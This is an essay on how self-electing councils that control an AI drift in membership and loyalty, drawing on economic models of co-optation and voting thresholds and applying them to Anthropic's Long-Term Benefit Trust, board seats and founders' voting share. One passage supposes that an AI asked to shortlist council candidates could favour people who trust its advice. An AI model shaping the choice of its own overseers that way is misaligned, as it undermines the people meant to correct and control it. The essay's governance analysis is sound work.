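The model probably understates the problem for a council that controls an AI, since *b* includes only the benefit of having a like-minded colleague. In the council of five, where any four keys direct the AI, a bloc of three can't direct it alone. But if one of the other two members dies, the bloc has three of the four remaining votes. Filling the seat takes only a simple majority, so the bloc can choose an ally and gain the fourth key. The benefit of choosing its own candidate now includes command of the AI, which may well be worth more to the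 bloc than any difference in ability. Once *b* exceeds *s*, a majority of any size always chooses its own candidate, and the council ends up with members from only one bloc.

The model also weakens the argument that members know best whom to choose. In one version, members can judge ability only within their own bloc, much as econometricians can judge another econometrician better than development economists can. The majority then considers the other bloc's candidate only if its own is mediocre, and even then it cannot tell whether she is able. With the one-in-four chances above, and assuming that the two candidates are never both able, she has a one-in-three chance of being able. The majority therefore prefers its own mediocre candidate unless it values ability more than three times as much as belonging to the bloc. So members may sincerely choose the best person they can recognise and still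 end up with a council of people like themselves.

Moisson and Tirole find that letting an outsider overrule bad choices can backfire if the outsider only sometimes knows which candidate is better. When *s* is only slightly larger than *b*, a majority that might lose a vote to the outsider wants a safety margin, so it rejects better candidates even when it has four of the five votes. Fines or public criticism for passing over a better candidate work better in the model, because they change what the majority wants without making its control less certain. However, it is unclear who could fine a council that commands an AI.

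All of this assumes that the members agree on what makes a candidate able, but on a real council they often won't. Ana, who wants the AI to do more work on mental illness, may think a psychiatrist is the strongest candidate, while colleagues who read the mandate more narrowly prefer a cancer specialist. Each side could pass over the other's candidate for years and believe it was choosing on merit.

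### Directors who joined after the chief executive

In Moisson and Tirole's model, the members choose newcomers to suit themselves. A body can also drift because the person it oversees influences the choice. Coles and colleagues looked for this in American companies, whose boards are supposed to monitor the chief executive and dismiss him if he performs badly.

Coles and colleagues measure co-option as the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. If four of ten directors joined after the chief executive, co-option is 0.4. The measure is crude, since it counts every later arrival whether or not the chief executive had any part in the appointment. But chief executives usually have some influence over the choice of new directors, and at the very least they approve the list of candidates. Average co-option was 0.47 in data from 1996 to 2010 on companies in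 the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies.

Companies often describe a dismissal as a voluntary departure, so Coles and colleagues counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. At companies with average co-option, these departures were clearly more likely after poor stock returns. When co-option was one standard deviation above average, at about 0.79, the link between poor returns and departure was almost two-thirds weaker. The link nearly disappeared where every director had joined after the chief executive.

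In the same estimates, chief executives were more likely overall to leave before 60 where co-option was higher, once other factors were held constant. Some of them surely left for better jobs. But departures were less closely linked to poor performance, a link one would expect to see if a board was monitoring properly.

Pay rose with co-option too. A chief executive whose directors had all joined after him earned about 22 per cent more than one whose directors had all been there before him, other things being equal. A more typical difference in co-option, of one standard deviation, was associated with about 7 per cent more pay, or roughly $345,000 a year. The extra pay does not seem to compensate for more risk, because the chief executive's wealth depended no more on the company's performance when co-option was higher, and possibly less.

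These are correlations, and a successful chief executive might have both higher pay and more say over the board. To address this, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules. The New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began to require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning directors who are not employees and have no other close ties to the company. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors. Because these directors joined after the sitting chief executive, the rule also increased co-option. The estimates based on this change again linked co-option to higher pay and to a weaker connection between performance and dismissal, although the result for dismissal was only marginally significant. Congress and the exchanges introduced many other reforms at the same time, so Coles and colleagues had to make assumptions to separate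 their effects.

### Why this looks like loyalty drift

Directors' official duties do not change as a chief executive's own appointees join the board, and their formal independence changes little. In the sample, the share of independent directors stayed at around 69 per cent however long the chief executive had been in office. But more and more of them had joined since he took over, so the official figures alone would not have shown how the board had changed.

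Independent directors who joined after the chief executive seem to have monitored him weakly, much like other directors who joined after him. Independent directors who were already on the board when he took office were associated with stronger monitoring and lower pay for him. They had usually helped to hire him, whereas the later arrivals may have felt that they owed him their seats.

Another possible explanation is that chief executives choose directors who already share their views, in which case the directors could be voting for what they sincerely think is best for the company. That would be closer to value drift. But the measure counts directors as co-opted only while the chief executive they joined under is still in office. If the difference in monitoring came only from directors' fixed opinions, it would be odd for it to depend so much on whether they joined before or after the present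 chief executive. Following the same directors from one chief executive to the next would be a better test of which explanation is right.

Even if this is loyalty drift, it might sometimes be useful. *The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that companies with more co-opted boards innovate more, perhaps because managers can take risks without fearing for their jobs. It also finds that pay and dismissal depend less on performance at companies with more co-opted independent directors. A chief executive who tries ten new drugs and fails with nine may deserve that protection. The case for giving an AI the same protection is much weaker, because a council that overlooks a few early failures may not get a chance to correct a later one.

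Someone designing a council therefore has to keep whoever it oversees out of the choice of members. If the council oversees a developer, the obvious danger is that the developer's chief executive will influence the choice, but the AI could also influence it if the council directs the AI itself. If the members asked the AI to find candidates and summarise their records, it would know far more about the candidates than they did. It could favour people who tended to trust its advice, even if everything in its summaries was true. After a generation, every member could have been chosen from a shortlist the AI had written.

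## Election by the remaining members: how the voting threshold limits drift

The refill threshold is the number of votes a candidate needs from the remaining members. It largely determines how fast one camp can take over a council and how far the members' opinions can move.

### Two camps on a five-seat council

Suppose three of the five members belong to one camp and two to another, and each member is equally likely to be the next to leave. (Under the staggered terms described earlier, everyone knows who leaves next.) Once one camp holds all five seats, no one is left to bring in members from the other camp.

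In a baseline without politics, each newcomer joins the camp of a randomly chosen remaining member. This could happen if the council drew lots to decide who names the newcomer. Suppose a five-member council is split 3–2. The larger camp loses a seat if one of its three members leaves and the newcomer copies one of the two opponents among the remaining four, which has a chance of 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. It gains a seat if one of the two opponents leaves and the newcomer copies one of its three members, which has a chance of 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10. When the split is 4–1, a gain and a loss each have a chance of 1/5.

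Because gains and losses are always equally likely, the larger camp's expected number of seats stays at three. It must end with either five seats or none, so its chance of ending with five is 3/5.

To find how long this takes, let *a* be the average number of replacements still to come when the split is 4–1, and *b* the number when it is 3–2. It makes no difference to the time which camp is ahead, so

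*a* = 1 + (1/5)*b* + (3/5)*a*

*b* = 1 + (3/10)*a* + (7/10)*b*.

In each line, the 1 counts the next replacement and the other terms count the replacements after it. The 7/10 covers the cases where nothing changes and the cases where the camps swap places at 2–3. The first equation gives 2*a* = 5 + *b* and the second gives *b* = *a* + 10/3, so *a* is 25/3 and *b* is 35/3, or about 11.7 replacements.

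Now suppose the remaining four members vote, each for their own camp's candidate, and a coin toss settles ties. There is a 2/5 chance that one of the smaller camp's two members leaves, in which case the larger camp has three of the four votes and takes a fourth seat. If one of the larger camp's own members leaves, the vote is 2–2 and the coin decides, so the larger camp has a 3/10 chance of staying at three seats and a 3/10 chance of falling to two.

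A camp with four seats can no longer lose, because it has at least three of the four votes whoever leaves. It takes the last seat when the lone opponent goes, which takes five replacements on average. If *p* is the larger camp's chance of winning everything from 3–2, and *t* the average number of replacements, then

*p* = 2/5 + (3/10)(1 − *p*) + (3/10)*p* = 7/10

*t* = 1 + (2/5) × 5 + (3/5)*t*, so *t* = 7.5.

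The departed member's missing vote affects the outcome. In Cai and Feng's model, from the early working paper *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*, the members admit a newcomer before one of them leaves, so the leaver votes too. With all five voting, there are no ties, and a camp of three wins every election.

| How the newcomer gets the seat | Replacements until one camp holds all five seats | Years, if members serve ten on average | Larger camp's chance of winning |
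|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the camp of a random remaining member | 11.7 | 23 | 60% |
| The remaining four vote, coin toss for ties | 7.5 | 15 | 70% |
| All five vote before the leaver goes | 7.5 | 15 | 100% |

How long a takeover takes depends on how long members serve. If they serve ten years on average, a five-seat council has a vacancy about every two years. If they serve twenty, one camp would hold every seat after about 47 years under random copying and about 30 under either kind of voting. Excluding the departing member from the vote gives the smaller camp a 30 per cent chance of winning but does not delay the takeover.

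When members leave at random, some seats change hands twice before others change once, so a full generation takes about 11.4 replacements on average. Under bloc voting, one camp will therefore usually hold every seat before the council completes a generation.

### Why members might vote as blocs

The voting figures assume members always back their own camp. They are more likely to do that if control is worth a lot to them, and Cai and Feng's model gives some idea of how much it must be worth. In the version they solve in full, a club has three members of two types, and candidates of varying quality appear one at a time. The members either accept a candidate or pay to keep looking. Members of the majority type share a prize every period.

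With a small prize and majority voting, good candidates of either type can get in, and control changes hands from time to time. With a large prize, two members of one type never admit anyone of the other type, however able, so the type that starts with the majority keeps it forever. The result depends on the quantity

*B* / (12√(*aτ*)),

where *B* is the prize, *a* now stands for the difference in quality between the best and worst possible candidates, and *τ* is the cost to each member of looking at one more. Cai and Feng show that the open arrangement is possible when this quantity is below 0.417, and the closed one when it is above about 0.345. Between those values either can occur, depending on what each type expects of the other. If *a* is 1 and *τ* is 0.01, permanent control becomes possible once the prize reaches about 0.41, less than half the difference between the best candidate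 and the worst. Command of a very capable AI would probably be worth far more than that.

A higher threshold doesn't necessarily help. In the working paper, unanimity beats majority voting when the prize is small, because candidates have to satisfy both types, which raises standards. When the prize is large, a lone member may veto every candidate from the majority's type, or both sides may veto almost everyone and leave the seat empty for a long time. But the published version, *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics* (Cai, Feng and Weng, 2018), concludes that unanimity promotes long-term welfare better than majority voting. The working paper measures welfare as the members' quality minus the cost of searching, which leaves out the dangers of an empty seat on a council that commands an AI.

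Insecurity can also make a majority less willing to give up seats. Moisson and Tirole find that a majority wants a safety margin when its members might miss a vote, just as it does when an outsider might overrule it. A camp that expects illness or absences may therefore want a fourth seat even if it has no plan to command the AI alone.

### How far opinions can move

Members of a real council may not divide neatly into camps. Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups*, treat opinions as points on a line and work out how far a council can move along it. As under co-optation, members prefer colleagues like themselves. At each step, a challenger stands against one sitting member and takes the seat if enough of the other members find her opinion at least as close to their own as the sitting member's.

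Alon and colleagues let an adversary choose both the challenger and the member she challenges. Any limit on drift that holds then also holds when the challengers are unsuitable or unlucky choices.

The five members described earlier would give 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the AI's work to mental illness. If a challenger needs only two votes from the other four, which is what Alon and colleagues mean by majority rule on a council of five, someone at 60 can replace the member at 10. The members at 40 and 50 are closer to her and those at 20 and 30 are closer to him, so she gets the two votes she needs. Someone at 70 can then replace the member at 20 in the same way. After five replacements the council stands at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, so every member would give more to mental illness than anyone on the original council.

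Percentages stop at 100, but on a scale with no end the council's opinions could keep moving forever. Alon and colleagues prove that this can happen to any council whose members all hold different opinions. The adversary first brings in people whose opinions are close to the middle member's and equally spaced, then moves the whole row along as described above.

One more vote changes the result. If the challenger needs three of the four, the person at 60 loses, because the member at 30 is closer to the member at 10 than to her. For a council of 2*k* + 1 members, let *L* be the number of votes required beyond *k*, and let *D* be the distance between the most extreme opinions at the start. With at least one extra vote, the middle member's opinion can never go further than

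*Dk* / (2*L* − 1)

beyond the original range. With five members *k* is 2, so one extra vote gives a limit of 2*D*. Here *D* is 40, which means the middle member can never go above 130 or below −70.

That figure is no use on a scale from 0 to 100, but the proof gives a better one for these five members. Their distances from the middle member add up to 20 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 60. Alon and colleagues show that whenever the middle opinion moves, this total shrinks by at least the distance moved. The total cannot fall below zero, so the middle opinion can move at most 60 points, from 30 to 90. Each move brings the members closer to agreement, and once they agree, the middle opinion can move no further.

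The middle opinion can still move a long way before it stops. Suppose the lowest member always leaves, and the newcomer is always the highest challenger who can get three votes. After eight replacements, the members are at 70, 70, 70, 80 and 80, and the middle opinion has risen from 30 to 70. It stops there because a challenger to any member at 70 needs the vote of at least one of the other two at 70, who will accept only somebody who agrees with them exactly.

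If all four remaining members must agree, every newcomer stays within *D* of the original range. For the five members here, the proof again gives a tighter limit than the general one. Alon and colleagues show that under this rule, the highest opinion plus the gap between the lowest two never increases. That sum starts at 50 + 10, so nobody above 60 can ever join, and by the same argument nobody below 0 can.

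| Votes needed from the other four | General limit | Limit for members at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | None |
| 3 | Middle member stays within 2*D* of the original range | Middle member never goes above 90 |
| 4 | Every newcomer stays within *D* of the original range | No newcomer is above 60 |

So drift on a five-seat council can be unlimited only if two of the four other members can replace a colleague. Requiring a true majority, three of the four, is enough to limit it. On a larger council, each further vote can lower the limit considerably. With 21 members, the limit is 10*D* for one extra vote, about 3.3*D* for two and about 1.1*D* for five.

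Alon and colleagues also ask whether a member can be immune, meaning that no series of challenges could remove him. They prove that, on councils of 7, 11, 15 and so on, this is possible only if a challenger needs more than about three-quarters of the votes. For a member to be immune on a council of seven, a challenger must need the votes of all six other members, and on a council of eleven, at least nine of the other ten.

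The immune member sits alone in the middle, far from two tight groups of equal size, one on each side. Replacing anyone in either group takes more than half the votes of that person's own group, because the other group and the middle member do not have enough votes between them. Each group therefore behaves like a small council with an extra vote. It can drift only a limited distance and never reaches the middle. Any challenger to the middle member is then further from one of the groups than the middle member is, and that group's members will vote against the challenger.

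Founders who hope to keep one trusted moderate in place by requiring unanimity would need at least seven seats. With five, the groups on either side of him would have only two members each, and a pair can move towards the middle even when everyone must agree. On a council with members at 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, for example, a newcomer at 30 can replace the member at 10, and one at 40 can then replace the member at 20. Four replacements later, the member at 50 can lose his seat too. The founders would also have to be sure they can trust the moderate, since a member whom nobody can remove would be an attractive person to bribe.

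The limits above assume that members consider only the current choice. A more calculating member might reject a challenger she likes because of how that person would vote in later elections. Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (1998) model societies that elect their new members, and according to Cai and Feng, strategic voting in that model can produce a variety of outcomes when a single vote is enough to admit a candidate.

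### When the seat is already empty

All of these limits depend on comparing a challenger with a sitting member. If the challenger's values are too different, the council keeps the sitting member. It can't do that if the member has died or resigned.

Suppose the member at 10 dies, and the only candidates are at 60 and 70. The survivors at 20, 30, 40 and 50 all prefer the candidate at 60. She wins even if the rule requires unanimity, although she would have lost to the member she replaces. If the member at 20 dies next and the candidates are at 80 and 90, the council's opinions shift again. The voting threshold no longer limits drift, and the members' opinions now depend on who nominates the candidates. The survivors could reject both candidates, but then the seat would stay empty.

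The result fits better where terms end while the holder is alive and willing to continue, as with the one-year terms of the trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors. A council replacing a dead member could try to imitate this by asking each survivor whether the candidate is at least as close to their view as the dead member was. Honest answers would restore most of the protection, since Alon and colleagues already allow an adversary to choose which member faces a challenge. But nobody could check the answers, especially on questions that arose after the death.

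Alon and colleagues also study groups that grow, where nobody leaves and each contest is between two outsiders, as it is when a council fills a seat after a death. The candidates' opinions fall at random along a scale, say from 0 to 100, and each member votes for the candidate whose opinion is closer to their own. If admission requires consensus, the group admits only people closer and closer to the two ends of the scale.

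Suppose a group's members range from 10 to 90. They can all prefer the same candidate only if the midpoint between the two candidates lies outside that range, which is true of only about 4 per cent of random pairs. In those cases the candidates are both below 20 or both above 80, and the less extreme one is elected. Each new member from outside the current range makes unanimity harder to reach.

Most rounds therefore produce no new member. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (Suzuki and Vetta, 2020) shows that the expected size of such a group grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the size requires roughly squaring the number of rounds. When people differ on two questions instead of one, growth is almost as slow if the possible opinions fill a square. If they fill a disc, the size grows with the eighth root of the number of rounds, so doubling it takes 256 times as many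 rounds. A council that needs unanimity to choose between outsiders should expect many failed elections, whatever shape the possible opinions form.

With majority voting, the candidate closer to the middle member always joins, and the group's middle opinion moves to the middle of the population wherever the founders stood. This shift is very slow if no one ever leaves, because the old members hold back change. Alon and colleagues estimate that a group of 500 with its middle opinion at 25 would have to admit around 220,000 people before it reached 40.

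Such a group can drift away from its founder even if he has a veto. In Alon and colleagues' version, positions run from 0 to 100, the founder stands at 100, and only the candidate closer to him can join. She gets in if a set fraction of the members prefer her to the other candidate. If that fraction is below half, the group settles into a mixture that leans towards the founder. If it is above half, the group ends up admitting only people ever closer to 0.

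Suppose two-thirds of the members must agree, and call the point on the scale with a third of the members below it the mark. The founder prefers the higher of the two candidates, who gets in only if the point halfway between them is below the mark, so at least one candidate must be below it. At least half of all newcomers land below the mark, where only a third of the existing members were, so the mark keeps moving down. The founder can get the higher of two candidates below the mark elected, but not the higher of two above it.

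The drift to the very end of the scale depends on how opinions are distributed in the population. Feldheim and Feldheim (2018) prove in *Convergence of the Quantile Admission Process with Veto Power* that the group settles for any distribution of opinions, but a high voting threshold still pushes it away from the founder. In one example, the founder stands at 0, and opinions have an average of 1 with a long tail above it. If 90 per cent of members must agree, a tenth of the group ends up beyond 4.5, whereas a tenth of the population is beyond about 2.3.

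These results don't apply exactly to a key-holding council, because its size is fixed. Still, if a founder wants both a veto and a large supermajority, the supermajority can defeat the purpose of the veto unless he also controls who the candidates are.

### How the refill threshold can undo the command threshold

Requiring votes from three of the remaining four members limited drift when challengers faced sitting members, but the same threshold can let a bloc take command. As the previous section noted, if an outsider's seat falls vacant, a bloc of three can fill it and get the fourth key it needs.

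As calculated earlier, when the council is split 3–2, the next vacancy has a two-in-five chance of giving the larger camp its fourth seat. If a coin toss settles ties, one of the camps reaches four seats after an average of 2.5 replacements, or about five years if each member serves for ten. The camp that starts with three seats gets there first 70 per cent of the time. After that, the two camps no longer have to cooperate to meet the command threshold.

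The bloc also has a reason to create vacancies sooner. It could make an outsider's time on the council unpleasant until he resigned. If three votes were enough to remove a member, it could expel an outsider and immediately elect an ally in his place. The rule for removals therefore needs as much care as the rule for appointments.

To prevent this, the refill threshold must be at least as high as the command threshold. A bloc one key short of command then cannot supply the missing key by itself. On the five-seat council, all four remaining members must therefore agree on every newcomer.

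### Deadlock and the second vacancy

If filling a seat takes four votes, a single member can reject every candidate. He may have a good reason, but he also gains from keeping the seat empty, because he can veto any order to the AI until it is filled. Ben, who votes for whatever suits a drug company, could keep rejecting candidates and use his veto to demand research that the company wants. His colleagues could end his veto only by electing someone he accepts.

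If members vote strictly by camp, nobody will be elected while both camps have a member among the remaining four. The rule works only if the council can find candidates both camps will accept. Such people may exist, but a camp close to controlling the council has little reason to look for them.

If a second member then leaves, the remaining three can neither direct the AI nor elect anyone, because both require four members. The council can never recover under its own rules, and what the AI does next depends on what its designers arranged for this case.

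This is a serious risk even if members never quarrel. Suppose members serve ten years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. If a seat stays empty for three months, there is about a 10 per cent chance that one of the remaining four members leaves in the meantime. The chance rises to about 33 per cent if the seat stays empty for a year, and 55 per cent for two years. Even if the council fills every vacancy in three months, there is about a 63 per cent chance that, at least once in ten elections, or roughly twenty years, a second seat empties before the first is filled.

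The designers could instead require the agreement of all remaining members, however many there are. Three remaining members could then fill both empty seats and restore the council. But if all three belong to one bloc, they can elect two allies and hold all five keys. Requiring a fixed number of votes risks permanent paralysis, while requiring a fraction of the remaining members lets a bloc take control whenever two outsiders' seats are empty at once.

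If the threshold for filling a seat dropped from four votes to three after a six-month deadline, a bloc of three could reject every candidate until then and elect its ally. A lottery between the two sides' candidates would be harder to exploit, because neither side could be sure of winning by waiting, and both might then prefer a compromise candidate to the gamble. But whenever the lottery filled a seat vacated by someone outside the bloc, the bloc would still have an even chance of gaining command, which is only slightly better for everyone else than certainty. The council could also let an outside body break the tie, but this would give that body some influence over who commands the AI.

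A larger council has more room for error. In each case in the table, the refill threshold equals the command threshold. The nine-seat example uses the six-of-nine rule Forethought proposes for the countries in its joint AI project.

| Seats | Keys needed to command | Votes needed to fill one empty seat | Members who can block an appointment | Vacancies that leave nobody able to command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
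| 5 | 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 | 4 |

With nine seats, Ben could not block an appointment without two allies, and the council could lose three members at once and still direct the AI. But a bloc would then need only two-thirds of the seats to command the AI, compared with four-fifths on the council of five. The designers could restore that protection by raising the command threshold to eight of nine. All eight remaining members would then have to agree on each newcomer, so Ben could again veto appointments on his own.

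## Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit board as self-perpetuating bodies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each put a body that chooses its own members above the people who run the company. Each body appoints directors, who appoint the managers who decide how to train the models, so neither body commands an AI itself. They are still probably the closest existing equivalents to a key-holding council, and both have already had to replace members.

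### How Anthropic's trust fills its seats

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. As Anthropic described it, the trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who elect and remove some of its directors. Within four years, the trustees were to choose a majority of the board. The trust's mandate matches the company's official purpose, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

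Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. The trustees elect all later ones, and each term lasts one year. They can therefore compare a colleague with a possible replacement every year, which is the condition under which a voting threshold limits drift best. Neil Buddy Shah, the first chair, still held the post in October 2026, so renewal must be possible. But if the trustees renew one another out of habit, they never make the comparison.

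When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The company therefore has some say in who oversees it. This could be harmless, or even useful if the company knows of a conflict of interest that the trustees have missed. But if the trustees never appoint anyone the company dislikes, the company has a veto in practice. The difference matters because American boards seem to monitor a chief executive less closely once most directors have joined during his tenure.

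Anthropic's announcement did not specify how many votes a new trustee needs, whether trustees vote on their own renewal, who can remove a trustee mid-term or how long a seat may stay empty. The trust agreement presumably answers some of these questions, but it was not public on 7 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post that examines the company's charter. loops also found signs in the charter of an unpublished voting agreement, which might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways. loops urged Anthropic to publish both documents and thought it might do so when it sold shares to the public.

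Anthropic filed for that sale on 26 October. The final prospectus is dated 18 November, and trading began the next day, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives an offer price of $83 a share and reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The investors will want a return, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's unusual governance.

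### Who has served

Two of the first trustees left within a year or so, for reasons given in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on LessWrong. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he ran. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

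| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left, or last known to be serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | 2023 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | Serving in October 2025 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that hosts effective altruism projects | 2023 | Serving in October 2025 |
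| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | 2023 | Left December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation | 2023 | Left April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security expert | By October 2025 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law, governance and international affairs | After October 2025 | Left August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive |
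| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist and former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 | Serving in October 2026 |

CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names Stubbs, Bernanke and Fontaine as trustees. With Shah, they hold four of the five seats, so at least three of the five original trustees must have left by October 2026. The trust has not completed a generation, because Shah, an original trustee, still has his seat.

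The trustees were slow to fill the first vacancies. Two seats were empty after April 2024, and the trust still had only four members in October 2025, so at least one seat stayed empty for about eighteen months. Two empty seats would have left the five-key council described earlier unable to act, but the trust could wait because its main task is to elect a few directors.

### What the turnover shows

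The trust's expertise has changed. In 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* counted at least two trustees with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. Christiano was the one trustee known mainly for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. None of the four newcomers became known for work in that field. The newsletter thezvi concludes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

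The trust's standards on conflicts of interest may explain part of this change. People who understand frontier AI tend to work for a developer, a regulator or an organisation that deals with both, and any of these jobs can create a conflict. If the trustees take these conflicts seriously, they will keep losing people like Matheny and Christiano, and will find it easier to replace them with a former central banker or a physicist. The trust could therefore drift away from AI specialists even if every trustee wanted more of them.

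It is much harder to tell whether the trustees' values have changed. The most visible evidence is whom they elect as directors. Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, was already on Anthropic's board when Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees left. Their later choices were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. All four had senior experience in large organisations, and none was an AI safety researcher, so the trustees seem to have wanted much the same kind of director before and after most of the turnover. This is only slight evidence against value drift, because there were just four appointments and a preference for experienced executives reveals little about what the trustees would want the AI to do.

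Cuéllar's move in August 2026 from overseeing Anthropic to working for it raises the question of loyalty. Ben, the council member, votes for whatever suits a drug company because it has promised him a job. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything similar, and Anthropic may simply have hired him because it had come to respect his work. But the requirement that trustees have no financial stake, as Anthropic describes it, concerns what they own while they serve. A trustee with no shares can still hope for a well-paid job afterwards, and every later trustee knows that a predecessor got one. A waiting period of a few years would deal with most of this problem, though it would put off some good candidates.

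The turnover shows a change in expertise and gives one reason to watch for loyalty drift. Outsiders could better judge whether loyalties had drifted if the trustees published their votes on directors and their reasons. Those records would show, for example, whether a trustee had opposed a candidate the company wanted.

### Four seats out of seven

The trust can influence Claude only indirectly. Its trustees choose directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the company trains Claude.

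According to loops, Anthropic's board had seven seats before the share sale. Ordinary shareholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four, a majority.

Kreps then resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not. By leaving the seat empty, the trust had lost its majority. It had also given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the deciding vote when the two halves of the board disagreed, because the charter allowed the chief executive to break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

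The arrangements for the listed company weaken the trust's control over its fourth board seat. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors on its own, and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, to appoint or remove that person. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) also reports that a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four choices. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the newspaper that the structure was "watered down".

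Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, describes the trust as having general authority to elect and remove a majority of directors. But on these accounts, the trust controls only three seats by itself. For the fourth, it needs someone the founders will also accept.

Suppose the trustees want a director willing to delay a profitable model, and the committee keeps refusing. The board stays split three to three. If the listed company's charter keeps the old tie-break, the chief executive decides tied votes. Even without a tie-break, the trust's three directors cannot dismiss him, because they lack a majority. The founders can get either result by withholding consent, much as Ben could benefit from keeping a council seat empty.

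Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to oversee nominations, which would make it harder for founders to control a nominating committee. But it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder has enough power over the election of directors. According to a Reuters report on KSL's website, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Amodei is a founder, and the committee limits the trust's control of the board.

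### From the directors to the model

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove him or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either. To remove him, the trustees would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, or replace directors who refused.

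Those directors do not work for the trust, and they have to balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. They may also own shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Hastings has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth, although that money is not meant for him. Liddell proposed to buy about $3 million worth. None of this is improper, but Anthropic's 2023 announcement listed payment in shares among the things that usually tie directors to stockholders. Anthropic's rule against financial interests covers the trustees but not the directors they elect, who make the decisions.

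The trust also has a right to advance notice of some major actions. loops gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object through the directors they have elected, but it does not let them block an action by themselves.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have. When the parties Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes get the final say. Anthropic bases this on its current legal responsibility for Claude and does not claim any special wisdom. The constitution also instructs Claude to withdraw its help if someone has stolen the model or an employee is trying to retrain it without authorization.

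The constitution makes Claude loyal to Anthropic as an institution, and the people who run it can change. This loyalty gives some protection against a thief or a rogue engineer, but much less against a lawful change in control of the company. If the founders' committee rejects every director the trust proposes, or stockholders vote to abolish the trust, Anthropic's decision-making processes are still official. Anthropic can also revise the constitution through those processes.

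### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven founders control a company called Founder LLC, which holds the only share of Class F stock. That share has no economic value but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders decides how Founder LLC votes, so any four can choose the three directors whom the trust does not elect. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect directors but gives it no other general voting rights.

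The founders also keep ordinary (Class A) shares. According to Financial Express, these give each founder 1.6 per cent of total voting power after the sale. If all seven vote together, they therefore have about 61 per cent of the votes on general matters. Public investors also buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but they can't outvote the founders even if they all agree. Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no vote.

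In the filing, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It has a reasonable case. They started the company because of their views about AI safety, have stayed together for five years, and have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. An investor who bought shares last week has shown no comparable commitment. But the founders are also the managers whom the trust is supposed to oversee, and each holds shares worth around $20 billion at the offer price, of which about $4 billion would remain after the promised donations.

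When a founder leaves, Founder LLC has no obvious way to replace them with another founder. Each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express, so the number needed for a majority falls as people leave. Directing the Class F share takes four of seven members, three of five, or two of three. If the Amodeis were two of the last three members, they could direct it by themselves.

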